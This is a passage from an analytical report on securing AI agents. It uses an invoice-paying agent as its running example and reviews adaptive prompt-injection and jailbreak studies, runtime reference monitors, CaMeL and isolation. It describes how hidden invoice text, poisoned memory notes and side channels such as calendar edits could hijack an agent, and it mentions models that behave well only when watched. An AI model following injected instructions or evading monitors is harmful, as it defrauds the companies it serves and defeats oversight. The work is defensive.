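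The version for real models has another problem, which is that a maximum prompt length makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a finite list could in principle give the right answer for each. Vassilev responds that there are not enough resources on Earth to test them all. That is surely right, but it makes the obstacle a lack of resources, and attackers' resources are limited too.

The proof also has little bearing on limits that don't depend on reading language, though Vassilev counts access rules, approval workflows and policy engines as guardrails. If the accounts department withholds the banking credentials from the invoice agent, no wording in an invoice can make the agent send money. Software can also compare the account number in a payment with the one on file and get the right answer every time. Vassilev's examples mostly concern information that a model has learned, such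 as how to make a bomb, which an operator can't remove as easily as a password. Even without the credentials, the agent could contribute to a fraud if an employee copied the fraudster's account number from its summary and made the payment.

### The comparison with ordinary software

Defenders of certification can reply that ordinary software is subject to the same theorems. No tool can decide for every program whether it will ever crash, yet aviation authorities can approve flight software because they only need an answer about the program under review. Programmers make this easier by writing code that is simple to analyse, for instance by using loops that must end after a fixed number of iterations. A certifier can reject any program that the tools can't verify.

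The same reply applies to more ambitious versions of the argument. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Rice's and Gödel's theorems to argue that absolute verification is impossible for a hypothetical AI system of very general ability, whether the system is fixed or modifies itself. A general impossibility of this kind still allows a proof about one particular system.

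For language models, however, nobody has such a proof. Engineers don't know how to build a capable language model that is simple to analyse, and they can't state "ignore instructions from strangers" as a mathematical property. The invoice agent also has to act on some of what strangers write, such as the amount and the due date. A certifier therefore has to test the agent by attacking it, so the argument over certificates depends much less on Gödel than on the results of those attacks.

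### How adaptive attacks change the results

In January 2025, NIST's AI centre, CAISI, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes hijacking tests on an agent running on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using some of AgentDojo's office tasks. On other office tasks that they had held back, the success rate rose to 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, messaging and banking settings, which the testers had not used to develop them.

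Repeating each attack 25 times also raised CAISI's average success rate across five harmful tasks from 57% to 80%. If every attack had a 57% chance on each try, at least one of 25 tries would almost always have succeeded, so some cases must have been much harder than others. A company would want to know whether the bank transfer was one of the hard cases, but the average doesn't show that.

That October, in a larger study called *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by the user to get round the model's rules). The defences included extra instructions, additional training and filters that scan text for attacks. The attacks came from automated programs that revised their attempts and from more than 500 people in an online contest.

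The often-cited 90% figure from this study is the success rate that attacks exceeded against most of the 12 defences, not the share of defences that failed. All 12 proved vulnerable, though most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Against one specially trained model, the rate rose from 2% to 96%, and the most resistant filter still let through 71% of attacks. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded on every scenario.

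According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited this success rate in comments to NIST that rejected "the model will refuse" as a security control. The study supports that position. It is less useful for estimating the cost of an attack, because Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers ample computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. They do argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can overcome it in a day.

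Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants in a contest with a $40,000 prize pool made about 272,000 attacks on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

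Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest, so participants had not run out of working attacks when it ended. A certifier who stopped testing after a week would probably have found more in the second week. But participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A fraudster sending an invoice to an unfamiliar company has neither advantage. Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks.

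CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that attacks developed against the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, though the reverse was not true. A fraudster might therefore be able to develop an attack against one company's agent and use it on another company that had chosen a cheaper, less resistant model.

### Results on newer models

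Some models have since become much harder to hijack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, gives results for 1,130 attacks collected from contestants on a new set of scenarios. An attacker with 15 tries had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. These results are the best evidence for the view that a certifier could vouch for a model's resistance.

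Other tests in the same document were less reassuring. Anthropic had an automated attacker make 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded in 0.56% of attempts, but at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Switching on detectors that inspect incoming text for injections reduced the number of scenarios to four. The attacker had trained on earlier models, so one trained on Opus 5 might have done better.

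*INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models in 41,824 runs, using 40 long tasks and 56 attack scenarios. A substantial share of the attacks worked, and more capable models were not reliably safer. Filters designed for ordinary chat also did poorly at spotting instructions hidden in an agent's environment.

The recent evidence that should most trouble a certifier comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), which used AI agents as the attackers. The researchers built 100 scenarios in which a model had tools from two unrelated fields. An attack succeeded if the model used a tool that had nothing to do with the user's request, such as recording someone's blood pressure when asked to book a tutor. Sixteen attacking agents worked together and had up to 320 tries at each scenario. The researchers switched off the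 defences that Google normally runs outside its models.

The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which a model withstood the first 150 attack attempts. Each column gives the results for a different attacking model.

| Model under attack | Attacks by Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacks by Gemini 3.7 Flash | Attacks by Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacks by Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 13% | 11% | 3% |
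| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 82% | 70% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 77% | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 9% | 7% | 5% |

The model under attack stays the same across each row. Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted in 79% of scenarios against the oldest attacker and 31% against the newest. Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every scenario until the attacker was another copy of Gemini 4 Argon. When the attacker had all 320 tries, its resistance fell to 66%, and the other six models in the study were between 1% and 10%. A certifier who tested with last year's attackers could have honestly awarded a certificate that misleads a buyer this year.

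Tests based on attacks from human contests would have missed this. Kurakin and colleagues note that recent Gemini models are vulnerable to fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from the Gray Swan contest platform, where Dziemian and colleagues collected theirs.

The DeepMind figures may overstate the danger to an invoice agent, because the researchers used harmless actions to test whether a model ignores stray instructions, rather than whether it recognises danger. A model that would record a blood pressure might still refuse to pay a stranger. In a smaller test with Google's outside defences switched on, a different attacker broke 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 tries, even though the model was Gemini 3.6 Flash. The outside defences probably help, but the comparison is rough because that attacker was weaker and had fewer tries.

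A fraudster who sent 320 doctored invoices to one company would also attract attention. But if the agent is sold to the public, the fraudster can buy a copy, test invoices on it in private and send the company only the one that works.

### Changes to the agent

Repeating the tests every few months would deal with some of this. By then, however, the agent will often have changed as well.

A seller can't assume that a new model version is at least as safe as the old one. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's tests of prompt injection in coding. Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.8, though slightly worse than the earlier Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5. In the system card that covers Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says a new model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

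An agent's settings also affect its security. Many models can write out their reasoning before they act, and a company can switch this off to save time and money. In the coding test described above, the attacker broke 23 of 40 scenarios when Opus 4.8 reasoned first and 38 when it didn't. With Opus 5, the attacker broke 13 when it reasoned and 8 when it didn't. The Opus 5 difference is small enough to be partly chance, but a certifier still couldn't assume that the safer setting for one version would be safer for the next.

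Tools can matter even more than the version. According to VentureBeat, attackers had no success in 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a coding setting. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. Suppose a certifier tested the invoice agent when it could only read email and look up records. If the company later let the agent use suppliers' websites through a browser, it could learn little from the old result about the agent's new exposure.

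Memory and data can change an agent without anyone installing anything. The invoice agent might save a note that a certain supplier "often changes banks" and then treat a new account number as normal. The certifier examined the same model, scaffold and tools, but not that note. A certificate could require the seller to clear the memory after each batch of invoices, but the agent would then lose anything useful it had learned.

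The number of possible versions also grows quickly. If customers can switch ten tools on or off independently, there are 1,024 combinations. With four choices of model and the option to switch reasoning off, there are 8,192. A certifier could test only the most dangerous combinations, but would first have to identify them, and the results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 suggest that guessing is unreliable.

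These measurements compare versions and settings in tests, so they don't directly measure drift in a certified agent after deployment. Measuring that would require testing a certified agent, leaving it in a real accounts department for six months, and running the same tests again. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. The argument from change therefore has good evidence that agents' resistance varies, but little evidence on how fast a typical certificate goes out of date.

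A change control plan, like those the FDA authorises for medical devices, would handle a planned switch of model reasonably well. But a note in the agent's memory would not trigger it, and neither would the arrival of a stronger attacker, as in the DeepMind experiment, where the models under attack had not changed. The certificate would need an expiry date as well as a list of permitted changes.

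### The price of an attack

NIST's announcement describes Vassilev's remedy. Red teams, testers who act as attackers, should constantly look for new adversarial prompts. Developers should update the guardrails to block whatever the red teams find. Operators should assume that an attack will eventually succeed, and should limit the damage and recover quickly when it does.

The proof gives less support to the second part than NIST suggests. If no finite set of guardrails is enough, the updated set isn't enough either. Experiments give better support for updating, since they indicate that it stops old attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed ways of disguising a request hardly worked any more, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's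 answers.

Google describes a similar continuous programme for its Workspace products, in which red teams and outside contributors look for new prompt injections so that engineers can improve the defences. Google DeepMind (2025) accepted that "no model is completely immune" and aimed to make attacks harder and more costly.

Vassilev has a similar economic aim, a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". To deter a thief, an attack usually only has to cost more than it brings in. Suppose a thief spends C to find an invoice that works, then uses it to steal V from each of N companies before the seller blocks it. The attack is profitable if N × V is greater than C.

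If finding the invoice costs $20,000 and each theft brings in $4,200, the fraudster makes a profit from the fifth company onwards. In Vassilev's remedy, red-teaming raises C, because the easy attacks are already blocked, and quick updates reduce N. A limit on payments to new accounts reduces V, and at $1,000 per theft the fraudster would need 21 companies to make a profit. This arithmetic doesn't apply to attackers who aren't after money. A hostile government might spend $20,000 to disrupt one company, and only a cost beyond its means would stop it.

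It is hard to say how close anyone is to this goal, because the experiments count attempts and successes, which are only a rough guide to cost. In the contest Dziemian and colleagues describe, the prize pool came to less than $5 per successful attack, but that leaves out the participants' time. The DeepMind results suggest that C may fall as models improve, since attackers can use the same agents that help a seller find weaknesses.

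A certificate could still give an estimate of C for one agent if it listed how much the testers spent as well as how many days they tried. It might show that testers using current AI models spent $50,000 in November 2026 without misdirecting a payment. A buyer could compare that sum with what a thief could gain from all the companies using the same agent, and would have reason to ask for a new test when the next generation of models came out.

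## The case for enforcing limits outside the model while the agent runs

A fraudster who can hijack the invoice agent at little cost still earns nothing if the payment tool blocks transfers to the fraudster's account. Supporters of runtime enforcement expect attackers to get past the model sometimes, so they want ordinary software to check every action the agent takes against fixed limits that the model can't change.

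### What companies told NIST

In its January request, NIST asked for ways to constrain and monitor what agents can access once they are in use. Perplexity, an AI search company whose agents have millions of users, made the clearest case for fixed rules. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a lightly adapted version of the company's response, describes three layers of defence. Filters look for attacks in incoming text, training makes the model more resistant, and limits on the surrounding system contain any attacks that get through.

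They argue that this last layer needs a deterministic part, one that always gives the same answer to the same call in the same circumstances. It would use conventional code to "block prohibited actions regardless of what the LLM produces". Their examples are lists of permitted tools, caps on how often an agent can move money or delete files, and checks on the format of values in a tool call.

Wallsten and Oh Lam overstate the agreement when they attribute this position to Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum, Elastic and CrowdStrike. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by AI developers, calls for "combining deterministic controls with dynamic, reasoning-based defenses" in its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), without giving priority to fixed rules. CrowdStrike, which sells security software, recommends detecting unusual behaviour and enforcing policies across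 an organisation in its *Request for Information Response* (2026), but doesn't call for a deterministic layer outside the model. It also warns that "fixed technical requirements may quickly become obsolete".

Amazon and Anthropic are closer to Perplexity's position. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, proposes a "security box", a set of deterministic controls outside the agent that all its interactions with the world must pass through. Anthropic told NIST that "hard boundaries at the execution layer catch whatever got through everything else". It would still combine several kinds of control, because each catches different failures.

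*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) takes a more absolute position, arguing that a system that usually follows its policy is not secure. If each attack has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, a fraudster who sends 20 doctored invoices has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. This is a good reason not to rely on the model alone. But a deterministic layer guarantees only that the agent obeys the rules someone wrote, and the company can still lose money if those rules are incomplete.

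### A monitor between the agent and its tools

The same software can be both the runtime monitor and the enforcement layer. It sits between the scaffold and the tools and handles each tool call in five steps.

1. The model outputs a tool call, such as a request to pay $4,200 to a certain account. The scaffold passes the call to the monitor instead of running it.
2. The monitor records the time, the agent's identity, the tool and the values in the call.
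3. It checks the call against its rules, along with a short record of what the agent has done so far. One rule might require the account number to match the one on file.
4. If the call passes, the monitor forwards it to the bank and adds the banking credentials, which the scaffold never sees.
5. The monitor records the bank's reply, updates its record of the task, and returns the reply to the scaffold.

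The monitor needs to hold the credentials. If the scaffold held them, a hijacked agent that could run code might contact the bank directly and make a payment without going through the monitor. Security engineers call software in this position a reference monitor. It gets control at every event the policy covers, blocks any that would break the policy, and is protected against tampering. *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, a set of slides, traces the idea to 1972.

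A monitor can do more than allow or refuse a call. The table shows six possible responses to a suspicious payment.

| Response | What happens to the $4,200 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The bank sends it, and the monitor keeps a record | It helps only afterwards |
| Warn | The bank sends it, and an employee gets an alert | The money may be gone before anyone reads the alert |
| Ask a person | It waits for an employee's decision | The employee may approve it without checking |
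| Block | The monitor refuses the call, and the agent continues | The agent may try another route |
| Halt | The monitor refuses the call and stops the agent | Genuine invoices go unpaid until someone restarts it |
| Roll back | The monitor restores the company's records to an earlier state | The bank may be unable to recover money it has sent |

According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, the software company Elastic proposed a more drastic response, in which a system learns how an agent normally behaves, isolates a suspicious one and rolls back its changes before the damage spreads. Rolling back changes would work well for supplier records, which a company can copy every night, but less well for payments.

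### What a monitor can enforce

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies which policies a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and stop the program. It treats each run of the program as a sequence of steps. Let Γ be the set of runs that a policy allows, σ a run, and σ[..i] its first i steps. The policy is a safety property if, for every σ outside Γ, there is some i such that every run beginning with σ[..i] is also outside Γ.

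Every run that violates a safety property does so at a specific step, and nothing the program does later can undo the violation. For example, "The agent never pays an account that isn't on file" is a safety property because the first such payment permanently breaks the rule.

Schneider showed that a monitor limited to observing a program and stopping it can enforce only safety properties. The monitor observes a single run, so the policy must define whether each run is acceptable without reference to other runs. It can't observe future steps, and the program might end at any moment, so it must stop a run as soon as the steps so far are unacceptable, even if later steps would have made up for them. It must also stop any run that violates the policy after a finite number of steps.

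Such a monitor therefore can't enforce the rule "The agent eventually pays every genuine invoice", since an unpaid invoice might always be paid later. Adding a five-day deadline would make the rule a safety property. But Schneider points out that some safety properties are still unenforceable, and he gives real-time deadlines as an example. Stopping the agent wouldn't prevent the deadline from passing with the invoice unpaid.

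A monitor also cannot enforce rules about information flow. Suppose the company wants nothing in its salary file to influence the emails an agent sends. Whether an email reveals a salary depends partly on what the agent would have written if the salary had been different, but the monitor has access only to what the agent did write. The company can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as "no emails after opening the salary file", which prevents leaks by email but also blocks harmless emails.

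Several monitors can run at once and together enforce all of their rules. A company can therefore write one simple rule for each danger and add another rule when it discovers a new danger.

These results assume that the agent can't tamper with the monitor and that the monitor sees every relevant step. The second is harder to meet than it looks. Schneider notes that a rule against sending messages works only if whoever writes it has identified every way to send one, including any "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. In an example from Anthropic, an agent without access to email passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. The accounts department could likewise guard the tool that edits bank details but forget that the agent can also change them by importing a spreadsheet of supplier records.

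### Monitors that hold or add actions

Later researchers also let the monitor suppress one of the program's actions or insert an action of its own, as *Edit automata* explains. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved that such a monitor can enforce every reasonable safety property and some other rules. They call a property reasonable if software can check it and a program that does nothing satisfies it.

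A monitor that can hold back actions can enforce more rules than one that can only stop the agent. It reports an action to the program as complete, but releases it only once the whole sequence is acceptable. Suppose the company requires every batch of payments to end with an entry in its ledger. This rule is not a safety property, because a batch breaks it after the first payment but satisfies it once the agent writes the entry. A monitor that could only stop the agent would have to do so at the first payment. One that can hold actions queues the payments until the agent writes the entry, so no money leaves the account if the entry never comes.

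Ligatti and colleagues call the rules that this method can enforce infinite renewal properties. An endless run satisfies such a rule exactly when it keeps reaching points at which everything so far is acceptable. The ledger rule qualifies because each entry completes a batch. A rule that the agent must eventually close every file it opens does not qualify if the agent can have two files open at once. The agent might always open another file before closing the last one, so all the files might never be closed at the same time.

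Pretending that an action has happened also fails when the agent needs a real answer from outside. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that sends an email and waits for the reply. The monitor can't fake the reply, and it can't take the email back once it is sent. If the ledger entry has to include the bank's confirmation number, the monitor must likewise send the payment to get the number. Since agents spend much of their time waiting for answers from other systems, holding actions back is probably less useful for them than in theory.

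### A two-state policy for the invoice agent

Anthropic remarks in its filing that an agent that makes payments may not need to be able to pay just anyone. If the accounts department follows this advice and limits the payment tool to accounts in the supplier records, the fraudster has to change those records. The fraudster could try to do this through the agent if it also has a fourth tool, which edits suppliers' bank details.

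The company adds a rule that once the agent has read untrusted text, a person must approve any change to bank details. Emails and their attachments count as untrusted, but the employee's typed instructions and the supplier records do not. The monitor only has to track whether the agent has read any untrusted text, so it has two states, "clean" and "exposed". Each task starts in the clean state.

| State | Tool call | Monitor's response | Next state |
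|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Read an email or attachment | Allow | Exposed |
| Clean | Change bank details | Allow | Clean |
| Exposed | Change bank details | Hold for approval | Exposed |
| Either | Anything else | Allow | No change |

This rule is a safety property because one unapproved change in the exposed state breaks it permanently. Basin et al. (2012) confirm that Schneider's monitors can enforce access rules based on a program's history. Schneider's own example has the same structure, with one state before a program reads a file and another afterwards, when it can no longer send messages.

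The monitor allows the following run. A supplier has moved banks, and an employee has phoned to confirm it. The employee types the new account number and tells the agent to update the record, then pay the week's invoices. The monitor is in the clean state and allows the agent to look up the supplier and change the number. The agent then opens the mailbox, which moves the monitor to the exposed state, and pays the invoices to the accounts on file.

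The employee types only "Pay this week's invoices." The agent opens the fraudster's invoice, and the monitor moves to the exposed state. The agent follows the hidden text and tries to replace the supplier's account number. The monitor holds the tool call and shows an employee the old and new numbers. The employee phones the supplier, learns that the account number has not changed, and rejects the request. If the agent goes on to pay the $4,200, the money goes to the real supplier's account.

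The policy can permit a harmful run. On Monday, the agent reads the same invoice but saves a note in its memory: "Supplier has changed banks. Update the record before the next payment." The monitor allows this because saving a note doesn't change any bank details. On Tuesday, a new task begins in the clean state. The agent reads its note, changes the account number without anyone's approval, and pays the fraudster.

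The monitor applied its rule correctly both times. Anthropic warns of this kind of attack, in which planted text enters an agent's memory and influences its actions long after any filter has examined it. The company using the agent could fix the policy by marking all notes written in the exposed state as untrusted, so that reading one on Tuesday would put the monitor back in that state. Even then, the agent could pay a genuine bill twice, because doing so involves no change to bank details.

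Distinguishing between the two states is also less useful for this agent than for others. An agent that pays emailed invoices is exposed from almost its first call, so the rule requires approval for almost every change to bank details. The distinction is more useful for a general office assistant, which might do half its work without reading anything from a stranger.

### Fixed rules, anomaly detectors and second models

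A monitor can apply fixed rules, compare each action statistically with the agent's past behaviour (anomaly detection), or ask a second language model whether the action looks right. The table compares these methods. Its delays are rough estimates, and the one for a second model assumes two seconds to judge each of the forty calls needed to pay ten invoices.

| Method | What it can guarantee | What it misses | Delay |
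|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | No call that breaks a rule goes through, if the monitor sees every call and works correctly | Harm that no rule describes, such as a bill for goods that never arrived | Usually too short to notice |
| Anomaly detection | Nothing about any particular action | Fraud that resembles normal business, such as a $4,200 payment to a regular supplier | Short for each call, but it first needs records of normal behaviour |
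| Second model | Nothing, because its answers are also probabilistic | Attacks that persuade both models | About 80 seconds for the batch |

The two probabilistic methods can catch things nobody thought to prohibit. A second model might flag an invoice that charges for 400 chairs when the company has 30 employees. But the fraudster's hidden text might also mislead that model, and text filters have a poor record against adaptive attacks. Li and colleagues consider the heavier detection methods often impractical for agents in live use, because even a small delay for each check adds up over a long task. They also warn that most alarms will be false when attacks are rare.

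Fixed rules also have a weakness, because they can miss what *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) describes as oversharing. A rule can prevent an agent from contacting an unapproved address but not from sending too much information to an approved one. The invoice agent has to write to suppliers, for example, but it shouldn't tell one supplier what another charges. Some systems ask a model to judge whether each message is appropriate, which makes enforcement probabilistic again.

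The paper instead proposes turning such judgements into fixed checks. Software would label each piece of data, then check the sender, recipient, task and labels every time the data moved. A price labelled "Supplier A" could go only to Supplier A and the accounts department. The check itself would be reliable, but it depends on correct labels. Labelling a price is easy when it comes from a database field and much harder when it appears in the middle of an email. If a model attaches the label, an attacker may be able to fool the model.

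A company can combine deterministic rules with probabilistic checks without losing the rules' guarantee if the checks can add restrictions but never remove them. For example, a second model could hold a payment that the rules allow, but it couldn't release one that they block. An attacker who fooled the second model could still do only what the rules permit. The Frontier Model Forum's combination of deterministic and reasoning-based defences could work this way, though its filing doesn't include that detail.

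### What enforcement costs in finished tasks

The best-known experiment to measure both security and task completion tested CaMeL, a 2025 system that Li and colleagues cite as an example of fixed control over an agent's steps.

CaMeL divides the work between two models. The privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. For "Pay this week's invoices", the program might find the invoices, get the supplier and amount from each, look up the account on file, and pay. The quarantined model reads the invoices and fills in the amounts, but it has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks which values came from untrusted text, and prevents those values from influencing sensitive operations in ways the policy prohibits.

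The fraudster's hidden line can't add a step, because the model that plans the steps never reads it. It might still make the quarantined model return $42,000 instead of $4,200, so the company would also need a rule that checks amounts against its purchase orders.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, who built CaMeL, report in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) that it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Seven percentage points is a modest loss for a guarantee that attackers can't get around by rewording an injection. The guarantee covers the flow of actions and data, but not the accuracy of what the quarantined model reads. AgentDojo's tasks are also fairly short and use a known set of tools, which makes it easier to plan every step in advance. The loss could be much larger for an agent that has to read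 one document to find out what to do next.

There is less evidence for other systems. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of permission systems for agents, identifies twelve that enforce their policies deterministically, either through automatic checks that involve no AI or by asking the user. Many of the systems it covers define their policies in a precise formal language, but none has a proof that its software enforces those policies correctly. A bug in the monitor could therefore let through a call that the policy forbids, though such a bug is easier to find and fix than a weakness in a language model.

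### Isolation

Rules about tool calls don't help much if the agent can run its own code, because the code may do things no tool offers. Isolation limits the damage by confining the agent to part of a computer. Anthropic points out that a hijacked model in a sealed environment with few tools fails in the same way as one with access to all the company's files and passwords, but does far less harm.

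The two usual ways to isolate an agent are containers and virtual machines. A container gives a program its own view of files and processes but shares the host computer's kernel, the core part of the operating system that controls memory and hardware. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel. An agent that exploits a kernel flaw from inside a container may gain control of the host and every other container on it. In a virtual machine, the agent would control only that machine's kernel, and would need another flaw in the software that separates the machines to reach the host.

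Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, urged NIST to favour virtual machines for this reason. Virtual machines generally use more memory and take longer to start, which matters to a company that creates a fresh environment for each of thousands of short tasks. The extra protection seems worth the added memory and delay for an agent that runs code from strangers, but an agent that can only call three fixed tools needs it less.

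Anthropic calls network traffic leaving the environment a choke point, since stolen data has to pass through it. It adds that a tight boundary lets the company give the agent more freedom inside it. A coding agent in a virtual machine with no internet access could delete and rewrite files without asking permission, because the worst it could do is ruin a copy.

Isolation wouldn't have stopped the invoice fraud. The agent has to reach the bank to do its job, and the fraudulent payment would leave through the same approved connection as the genuine ones.

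### Rules for open-ended tasks

The invoice agent is an easy case for fixed rules because its owner can describe a correct payment in advance. Li and colleagues concede that systems like CaMEL need someone to define the legitimate sequences of actions beforehand, and that nobody has solved how to do this for agents that accept new and complex requests.

BSA, a trade group for software companies, made a related objection to NIST. According to Cybersecurity Dive, BSA said that "static policy enforcement" is difficult because agents switch between tools, and that their unpredictable behaviour makes them hard to control with rule-based measures. The point about tools is a good one, because each new tool can open a route that existing rules don't cover. Unpredictability is a weaker objection, because a rule against paying unlisted accounts works equally well whether or not anyone can predict when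 the agent will try to pay one.

Rules can limit how far damage spreads when an agent does broader work, such as coding, but they can't ensure the work is good. A coding agent's owner can easily confine it to one project's folder, forbid it to publish anything and deny it the company's passwords. No fixed rule can determine whether the 200 lines it has just written contain a subtle security hole, so a person or another program has to check the quality of the work.

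Detailed rules also become hard to maintain. Li and colleagues suggest starting from role-based access control, which grants permissions to a job instead of to each individual. The invoice agent would get the permissions of a payments clerk. They would also limit total risk, so that the monitor could block an otherwise acceptable action because of earlier ones. For example, the monitor could allow at most $10,000 a week to accounts whose details changed in the past month. A fraudster who had altered five suppliers' records and billed $4,200 to each would then receive two payments that week instead of five.

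The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* proposes another way to deal with agents whose uses can't all be listed. It agrees that restricting the model's behaviour is insufficient, but would reserve the most powerful hacking capabilities for users who are traceable, expert and well controlled. Although that could keep dangerous agents away from criminals, it wouldn't protect an honest company whose own agent had read an invoice containing malicious instructions.

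### Approval by people

When no rule can settle a case, the usual solution is to ask a person. *How Agents Ask for Permission* classifies this as deterministic enforcement because the software always asks, but the person's answer may be no more reliable than a model's.

The company's agent makes four calls for each invoice, which adds up to about 80,000 calls a year, or 320 every working day. If an employee had to approve each one, there would be little point in using the agent. Anthropic uses the term "consent fatigue" for the habit of approving requests without reading them, and expects it to get worse as agents work faster and manage other agents. The two-state policy requires far fewer approvals. If one invoice in 200 leads to a request to change bank details, the employee will see about two requests a week and have time to phone the supplier about each one.

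Saving people's attention conflicts with having firm guarantees. Of the surveyed systems that try to minimise the burden on users, five emphasise deterministic enforcement and two define their policies formally, but none does both.

Li and colleagues propose that users set a level of risk above which the agent must ask. This could work if fixed rules calculate the risk, for instance from the amount and the age of the account details. If the agent's own model estimates it, the text that hijacks the model could also make it rate the risk as low. They also suggest that agents learn when to ask from a user's past approvals, but an employee who had clicked "allow" fifty times without reading would teach the agent to stop asking.

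Models can also request clarification from the user on their own. Anthropic found that Claude did so on 16.4% of turns in the most complex tasks, more than twice the rate in the simplest. These requests are well suited to resolving honest misunderstandings, such as whether "clear the overdue invoices" means paying them, but they offer little protection against an attack because a hijacked model is unlikely to make them.

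Anthropic also recommends showing people a plan before the agent starts. Its coding tool, Claude Code, has a mode in which the agent can only read files and ask questions until it has presented a plan. The plan helps only if it is short enough to read. As with the "flight plans" that NIST mentions, the enforcement layer would also have to keep the agent from departing from the plan. The plan would have to include the account numbers, because if the employee approved only "pay ten suppliers", the agent could still choose where the money went.

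## How well monitoring of deployed agents works

A rule that limits payments to accounts on file won't detect that an agent has paid the same bill twice. Catching such errors takes monitoring, and all three views of agent security depend on it. Rushby's kind of certificate requires monitors to check its assumptions, Vassilev's constant updating requires information about which attacks are working, and an enforcement layer requires monitoring to catch harm that no rule describes. The evidence from 2026 suggests that running monitors can often detect an agent's bad behaviour. In the worst cases that year, the companies had not switched monitors on or had not followed up early signs.

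### NIST's study of monitoring

For NIST's study, Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025. About 200 outside experts attended, along with staff from more than ten federal agencies. The researchers sorted the material into six categories of monitoring, which the table applies to the invoice agent.

| Category | Question | Something the company could measure |
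|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The share of payments that reach the right account |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | How often the connection to the bank fails |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent and useful to people? | How long employees look at a request before approving it |
| Security | Is it open to attack or misuse? | Attempts to change suppliers' bank details |
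| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Whether the logs go back as far as the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether small suppliers now wait longer for their money |

Rao and colleagues collected views and published findings but did not test any monitors, so their study is more useful for understanding why monitoring is hard than for estimating how often it fails.

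Drift, a gradual change in an agent's inputs or performance, is hard to detect. Suppose suppliers adopt a new invoice layout, and the agent's rate of wrong payments doubles from one in 1,000 to one in 500. The company pays about 5,000 invoices a quarter, so it should expect ten wrong payments instead of five. Even at the old rate, ten or more would occur in about 3% of quarters, so the accountants would need about three months of data to be fairly sure the rate had risen. They would also need to know which payments were wrong. According to the study, reliable answers to check a system against are often late, expensive or missing. The company might learn of a wrong payment only when the real supplier complains.

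The records are often scattered too. The email provider, the model host, the scaffold vendor and the bank may each hold part of the log for a single payment, and they may use different names for the same agent. Groups of agents are even harder to monitor. According to one paper in the review, communication delays make it impossible to record what all of them are doing at the same instant.

Rao and colleagues list only one barrier specifically under security, which is deceptive behaviour. If a model behaves well only when it is being watched, a clean record may give its operators false reassurance. Records from outside the agent give some protection. If the invoice agent pays the wrong account, the bank statement will show it, even if the model's own text sounds cooperative.

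Companies also share little of what they find. Workshop participants complained that nobody has much incentive to report incidents and that much of the relevant information is proprietary. Existing incident databases each use their own criteria, and participants thought that news coverage heavily influences what gets recorded. A second company using the same invoice agent may therefore never hear about the fraud at the first.

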